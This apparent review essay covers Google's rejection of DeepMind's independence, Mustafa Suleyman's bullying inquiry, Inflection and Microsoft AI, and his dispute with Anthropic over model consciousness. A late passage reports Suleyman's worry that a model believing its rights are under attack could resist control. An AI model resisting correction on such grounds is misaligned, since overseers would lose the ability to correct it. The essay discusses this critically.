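The first attempt to prevent Google from deciding on its own how to use AGI was a safety board of outsiders, which met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, and by the end of the year both were backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI. In a passage that one reviewer quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited them in good faith and that they used what they heard to double-cross him. This is plainly Hassabis's side of the story. Musk, for his part, worried in a 2016 email that DeepMind wanted to build "one mind to rule the world", as his lawsuit against OpenAI later revealed.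 Whoever was at fault, the design was weak because outsiders who understand AI and are rich enough to stand up to Google are also unusually well placed to start a competitor.

Google was then reorganising itself as Alphabet, a group of separate companies, and Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of them. The 3-3-3 board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, so either side would have needed at least two independents to outvote the other. Without that support, Alphabet could not have forced DeepMind to deploy a dangerous system for profit, and the founders could not have pressed ahead out of enthusiasm. Much would have depended on who chose the independents, as it did with the health panel.

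Alphabet had obvious reasons to refuse, since it would have owned DeepMind and paid its bills while holding only a third of the votes. People familiar with the talks told reporters in 2025 that executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, considered AI too strategic to let go. They also contrasted DeepMind, whose only customer was Google, with Google's self-driving-car project, now Waymo, which could expect many customers and did become a separate company.

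The founders also planned to leave Google entirely. They wanted $5 billion in funding to do it, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion, which is surprising if Hassabis really felt that Hoffman had double-crossed him. The plan was meant to stop Google from simply saying no, since founders who couldn't leave would have to accept whatever it offered. It is hard to tell how much the threat worried Google, which owned DeepMind's technology and supplied its computers. At the rate Google later spent on research in London, $5 billion would have lasted about five years.

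In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Aviemore, in the Scottish Highlands, that they intended to separate from Google. They wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest company", without shareholders or dividends and bound to a public-interest charter. If DeepMind had no shareholders, nobody could insist that it put profit before its charter, and nobody could buy it. The plan went well beyond the 3-3-3 board, which would have left Alphabet as the owner. Google stood to lose the company it had bought and perhaps first claim on the most valuable technology in the world.

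DeepMind and Google got as far as a term sheet, the outline that lawyers later turn into a contract. The 2018 version provided for $15 billion over ten years. That $1.5 billion a year would have kept DeepMind from having to give up its independence the first time it ran short of money, but Google would have been funding a company it no longer controlled. The deal collapsed that April. One reviewer concluded from the book that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had been a bit short-sighted about AI in those years, but that can't be the whole explanation, since an executive who saw little future in AI should have been happier to let DeepMind go.

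### Documents, memories and earlier reports

Mallaby saw internal documents, which would normally record details such as the make-up of the board and the money in the term sheet, so those details are probably accurate. His account of Hassabis's anger after the SpaceX meeting must come from Hassabis's own memory or from people he confided in. Hoffman's pledge is harder to judge. Even if someone wrote it down at the time, a promise of a billion dollars towards a company that does not yet exist is easy to make, and he might never have had to pay it.

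Earlier press accounts agree with Mallaby on the outline. Several people told reporters in 2025 about the Scottish retreat and the plan to break away, though some of them may also have been Mallaby's sources. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that an agreement made at the time of the sale gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, and that all three founders sat on the board. If so, the founders already had in writing much of what they later asked for. But the agreement would have mattered only once AGI existed, and people might well have disagreed about whether DeepMind had built it.

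The press accounts differ more on when the talks ended. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had told staff in April that Google had called off the talks. In Mallaby's account, the deal had collapsed three years earlier. Both dates could be right if the two sides kept discussing weaker arrangements, or if DeepMind put off telling the staff who had been at Aviemore to avoid disappointing them.

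### Personal influence or binding rules

Mallaby reports that Hassabis and Suleyman both concluded from these years that the talks were futile and that a well-placed person can do more for safety than a governance structure can. Mallaby agrees, with some hesitation. The Wire's reviewers say Hassabis now simply hopes to be in the room when people make the important decisions. They call this "the best comfort available" and add that it isn't much.

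The lesson suits both men, since each went on to run AI at a very large company, and it does not follow from what happened. The failed talks show that Google would not give up control of a company it already owned, but they are very little evidence of how a binding structure would have worked if Google had accepted one. The founders had the most bargaining power in early 2014, before the sale, when they had a higher offer from Facebook. They would have done better to get the voting rights into the contract then.

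Google's promise on weapons and surveillance is a fair test of personal influence. The founders sold DeepMind on the condition that Google would not use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped those commitments in February 2025. Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika signed the post announcing the change, in which they argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

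Hassabis could hardly have been closer to the decision. Perhaps he argued against the change and lost, or perhaps he had come to think the world was too dangerous for the old promise. The second view is respectable, and a rule written in 2014 might have been wrong for 2025. But in either case, personal influence offers no protection. If Google had needed the consent of independent directors, it would at least have had to persuade people whose careers did not depend on the answer.

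People also lose influence when they leave their posts. Suleyman has left, and Hassabis still has great prestige but no longer manages the people who build Gemini, since he gave up the chief executive's post.

Binding structures have failed too. OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within days because most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board could not run the company without them. Formal power means little if the money and the employees can go elsewhere. A stronger version would give independent directors a veto over a few decisions, such as releasing a dangerous system or selling to an army, along with funding that the parent company could not withdraw. The 2018 term sheet, which included ten years of funding, was closer to this than anything OpenAI had. It is a pity that nobody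 got to try it, and Mallaby is right to hesitate.

### What Suleyman changed at DeepMind

Suleyman did make DeepMind pay attention to people outside research. By 2018 about a tenth of DeepMind Health's employees worked on design, and the team had spent thousands of hours following nurses and doctors around wards. The company published its hospital contracts and invited patients in to discuss its plans. The panel was impressed but found that these patients were not very diverse. DeepMind was also paying them in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which the panel thought was hardest on the poorest. Suleyman cared about social justice, so these criticisms must have embarrassed him.

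It is less clear that any of this changed the rest of the company. When the Streams team left for Google, the announcement described DeepMind as "a research organisation" that would keep applying AI to scientific and medical questions. This was closer to Hassabis's idea of the company than to Suleyman's. The energy project had shown that DeepMind's methods could be useful outside games, and researchers may have learned from that. But DeepMind built few lasting products of its own under Suleyman, and staff complaints about his management later damaged his standing.

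The ethics work had a similar weakness. In October 2017 the company launched DeepMind Ethics and Society, a unit advised by outside fellows that studied AI's effects on areas such as privacy, fairness and employment. It made these questions a normal part of an AI laboratory's work when few other laboratories employed people to think about them. But the unit could only advise, and had no power to stop a project. One of its first fellows was James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey, who seven years later signed the post that ended Google's promise on weapons.

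## Suleyman's departure, Inflection and Microsoft AI

Suleyman stopped running DeepMind Applied in the summer of 2019, about fifteen months after the talks on independence collapsed. By Mallaby's account, staff complained that he bullied them, and an outside lawyer investigated for about three months. The lawyer found misconduct and described it in a report of about 25 pages. Suleyman agreed to take a sabbatical, and on 21 August 2019 Bloomberg reported that DeepMind had placed him on leave.

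### What staff alleged and what the lawyer found

The first public explanations did not mention bullying. Turner and Bergen (2019), in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, connected the leave to controversy over projects Suleyman had led and discussed the Royal Free affair at some length. A DeepMind spokeswoman told them that he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". The next day, Sifted asked in *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave from AI lab* (2019) whether Google and DeepMind had fallen out. Readers that summer could reasonably have concluded that he had lost his job over patient data.

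The complaints became public in early 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties because of them. Google and DeepMind then issued a joint statement, which appears in The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, a reprint of a CNBC report. They confirmed that staff had raised concerns, that an external lawyer had helped investigate them, and that "as a result" Suleyman was having professional training and no longer managed large teams. They refused to say what the lawyer had concluded.

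More serious allegations followed that August. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) summarises an investigation by the news site Insider, whose sources described years of bullying and public humiliation. One former employee remembered Suleyman saying "I crush people". At least two incidents reportedly ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. Companies often settle to avoid a dispute, so the payments don't prove the allegations, but their size suggests that the complaints were taken seriously.

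Suleyman has admitted to being a harsh manager, which is much less than Insider's sources alleged. He told the Journal that he had driven people too hard, and he apologised "unequivocally". In 2022 he discussed it with Reid Hoffman on a podcast, transcribed in Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*. "I really screwed up," he said. He had been relentless, had expected unreasonable things of people and had cared more about speed than about how they felt. He had since worked with a coach, who interviewed some of his former staff. Hoffman was an old friend who had just brought him into his venture capital firm, so he was unlikely to press him hard, and he did not ask about humiliation or settlements.

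The press and company statements therefore support the outline of Mallaby's account, in which complaints led to an inquiry by an outside lawyer and Suleyman lost authority as a result. Mallaby adds, from unnamed sources, the length of the inquiry, the length of the report and the finding of misconduct. The finding is very plausible, since a company would be unlikely to keep a co-founder away from large teams after a lawyer had cleared him. But nobody has published the report, so outsiders can't tell which allegations the lawyer upheld or how serious the lawyer thought they were.

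Accounts also differ on the number of complaints. Suleyman spoke of "a couple of colleagues" in 2017 and 2018. An anonymous source told CNBC that staff had taken a number of complaints to a member of the Independent Review Panel, the outside experts who monitored DeepMind's health work. DeepMind announced the end of that panel in November 2018, so the source's account fits Suleyman's dates, but it fits less well with his mention of only "a couple" of colleagues. Staff may have gone to an outsider because they did not trust anyone inside to act against a founder. Another panel member, the investor Eileen Burbidge, said she was glad the companies had taken the claims seriously and that she was still "a big fan" of his.

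The terms on which he left are harder to establish. *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding* (Shead, 2019) reports that Suleyman said he needed a "break to recharge" and that people expected him back by the end of the year. This matches the agreed sabbatical in Mallaby's account. The phrase "placed on leave" suggests that DeepMind gave him no choice. Both descriptions could be fair, because he may have agreed to a sabbatical without having much choice, given that the company had just received a report against him. If he expected to come back, Bloomberg's headline made returning much harder.

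### Hassabis's part in the exit

Mallaby attributes Hassabis's behaviour to loyalty to Suleyman, dislike of confrontation and unwillingness to share control. Loyalty and dislike of confrontation would explain why the company was slow to act. If the complaints dated from 2017 and 2018, and the lawyer finished shortly before the leave began in July 2019, the inquiry started at least three months after the last complaint. The same two traits would also explain why Hassabis let an outsider judge his co-founder, and why the result was a sabbatical instead of a dismissal. His unwillingness to share control would explain why the sabbatical became permanent.

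This explanation is reasonable, but it would have fitted almost any outcome. Mallaby could have credited loyalty if Hassabis had kept Suleyman, or control if Hassabis had sacked him at once. Hassabis would presumably also describe himself as loyal. The point about control is more believable because it does not flatter him, and Mallaby made it knowing that Hassabis would read the text.

Shead found from company filings that Hassabis owned 3,435,605 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares, or 20.9%, when Google bought the company. Suleyman owned 5.3% and Legg 4.5%. These stakes no longer gave anyone a vote after the sale, because Google owned everything, but they show that DeepMind had been more Hassabis's company than Suleyman's or Legg's. Suleyman competed with Hassabis for a while over what DeepMind should do, but he was in no position to take control of it from him.

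Some people will see the inquiry as a convenient way to get rid of him. Google had already taken over the health team, the largest part of what he had built, and the complaints were not new. The founders' earn-out, under which Google owed them further payments that depended on DeepMind's performance, had ended in March 2019. A founder forced out before then might have had a grievance that could cost Google money. The outcome also suited Hassabis, because it left DeepMind closer to the research laboratory he wanted.

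But several things suggest that this was an ordinary response to complaints. Staff made the complaints, apparently to more than one person, and Suleyman has apologised for the conduct behind them. Google was still keeping him away from large teams in 2021, more than a year after he had left DeepMind, when it had no obvious reason to do Hassabis a favour. The complaints were probably genuine and the inquiry justified. Convenience may well have affected what came next, because if Hassabis had badly wanted Suleyman back, he could have offered him a smaller job after some training, as Google did.

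### The end of DeepMind Applied

DeepMind had started to pull back from developing its own products before Suleyman left. The Streams team's move to Google, announced in November 2018, meant he no longer ran a unit of about 100 people day to day, and DeepMind dropped the DeepMind Health name. After he left, the climate team went too, and the laboratory stopped trying to market its own products. His talks with National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity network, had already failed.

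When Suleyman's move to Google became official in December 2019, Hassabis praised him warmly on DeepMind's website. He listed savings in data centres, longer battery life for Android phones, improvements to Google's app store and help for patients and nurses. All of it except the health work was for Google. Suleyman similarly told Hoffman that the applied team took research to market through Google, "our only customer". He thought this had worked rather well, because Google was big enough to be "a microcosm of the rest of the world". But having only one customer meant that Google could do without a separate applied division whenever it liked, since its own engineers could build the products.

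DeepMind's retreat from products lasted about four years. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain and asked Hassabis to build Gemini, a far bigger commercial product than anything Suleyman had proposed. The applied staff might have been useful by then, though they had little experience with language models.

### Google and Inflection

At Google Suleyman became a vice-president working on AI products and policy. Tech Brew calls this a promotion, because only two layers of management separated him from Sundar Pichai and he joined the Advanced Technology Review Council, which had real power over which AI projects Google pursued. In Mallaby's account he was a vice-president without staff, and Google described his job as an "individual contributor role". Tech Brew contrasts his treatment with Google's swift removal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its AI ethics team,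 after they produced research critical of large language models. The comparison is fair, although Google had at least restricted what Suleyman could do.

Suleyman left in January 2022 for Greylock, Hoffman's firm. He told Hoffman that OpenAI had taken his breath away by scaling up the transformer until it wrote text that looked human. That March he, Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Inflection AI, with Suleyman as chief executive. In June 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and Bill Gates.

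Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. The name stood for "personal intelligence", and Inflection designed Pi to be kind, curious and supportive, while rivals concentrated on code and office work. Pi would listen patiently to anyone at any hour, which seems to reflect Suleyman's background as founder of the Muslim Youth Helpline. Users often liked Pi, but there were too few of them, and Inflection had no good way to make money from conversation.

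In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff without buying the company. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, some $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that September that taking on a team together with its know-how amounted to a merger, then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered it a merger but had no jurisdiction, since Inflection did hardly any business in Germany.

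The episode has some bearing on the founders' old argument about control. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit. This structure was a weaker version of the global interest company that Suleyman and Hassabis had wanted DeepMind to become, and it did not stop the staff from leaving together for Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world.

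Mallaby's book is a biography of Hassabis, so his excerpt and interviews cover this part of Suleyman's life only briefly, mainly to support the lesson about personal influence that both men drew from Project Mario. That lesson fits Suleyman's choice of Microsoft quite well, but it makes his career look more planned than it probably was, since he first spent two years on a start-up that was running out of ways to compete.

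### Microsoft AI

Suleyman reported directly to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who put him in charge of the company's AI assistant, Copilot, and its other consumer AI, according to Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026). It was the largest product job Suleyman had ever had. By June 2026, however, Nadella had given Jacob Andreou the task of retooling Copilot, according to Herrera's *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026). Suleyman now leads the development of Microsoft's own models. Ali Farhadi runs the Superintelligence team, which Suleyman set up in November 2025. In Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), Farhadi describes the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency in AI.

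Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI on 7 December 2026, when he spoke at a conference in San Francisco. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer.’*, reports his forecast that models would outdo people at many or most digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". This allows more time than his February forecast, which was that AI would fully automate most computer-based work within 18 months. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, a similar date to Suleyman's but stated with less certainty.

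Suleyman also said that Microsoft was "deliberately" two or three months behind the best models because leading costs so much. That may be true, but a company that couldn't catch up would say the same thing. Three months is also a very short delay if the purpose is safety, and he expects training runs that use a thousand times today's computation.

### Humanist superintelligence and model welfare

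Suleyman calls his goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very powerful AI that serves people and stays under their control. He would often confine such a system to one field, such as medicine, so it would not count as superintelligence in the usual sense. In September 2026 Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models along these lines. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes a clear chain of command and constraints that put human control first.

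Suleyman has argued since 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. In an August 2025 essay, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he feared that people would come to believe such AI was conscious and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted AI that minimised the "markers of consciousness" and never claimed to suffer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that companies should avoid such systems but disagreed that they were inevitable, because conscious-seeming AI is "a design choice". Fortune (2025) reported the exchange and added that companies have a commercial motive to include some of the features Suleyman warns about. Pi had several of these features. Although it told users that it was an AI, it was built to comfort people and so was bound to appeal to their empathy.

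Suleyman now criticises Anthropic, which trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay of 16 September 2026, in which he wrote that this training teaches Claude to expect that it may be conscious. In his view, Claude then repeats the idea persuasively in the first person, and people mistake the result of its training for an inner life. He gives two arguments for stopping this, one stronger than the other.

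One of Suleyman's claims is that models cannot suffer. He holds that anything able to suffer deserves moral protection, as animals do, but that suffering requires a "biologically instantiated pain network". When the interviewer in San Francisco mentioned research that had found patterns inside models which work somewhat like pain, Suleyman answered that nothing in biology corresponds to them. This only restates his premise. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether suffering needs living tissue or just the right organisation in any material. He may be right, but his argument doesn't justify so much confidence.

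Suleyman's other argument is that a model that has learned to ask how it feels about an instruction, or to think its rights are under attack, could be very hard to control. This does not depend on whether models are conscious, and people who worry about existential risk should take it seriously. Anthropic has a partial answer, since it asks Claude in its constitution to give priority to not undermining human oversight, and a model can refuse a task without resisting correction. Suleyman also exaggerated a little when he said Claude can leave a conversation if it feels offended or upset. Anthropic says it gave two models that ability for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic but is also trying to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models, so Suleyman has commercial reasons both to support Anthropic and to criticize it.

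Most of this fits the man Mallaby describes. Suleyman still judges AI by what it does for ordinary people, and he still has little patience for remote or speculative dangers. When Herrera asked about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, he called it "not really a helpful frame". His concern for workers is harder to recognise. In a January 2024 headline in Fortune's *DeepMind* archive, he warns that AI is "fundamentally labor replacing" in the long term, but he has since spent his time building systems that would replace workers.

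His views on oversight have changed more. In September he called on laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", which recalls the Independent Review Panel. But he also listed reasons it would be hard to place evaluators inside companies, starting with finding a neutral one, and he would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. Microsoft wrote its own code of conduct and can rewrite it. He spent years trying to get Google to give up that sort of arrangement at DeepMind, where he wanted independent directors with votes.
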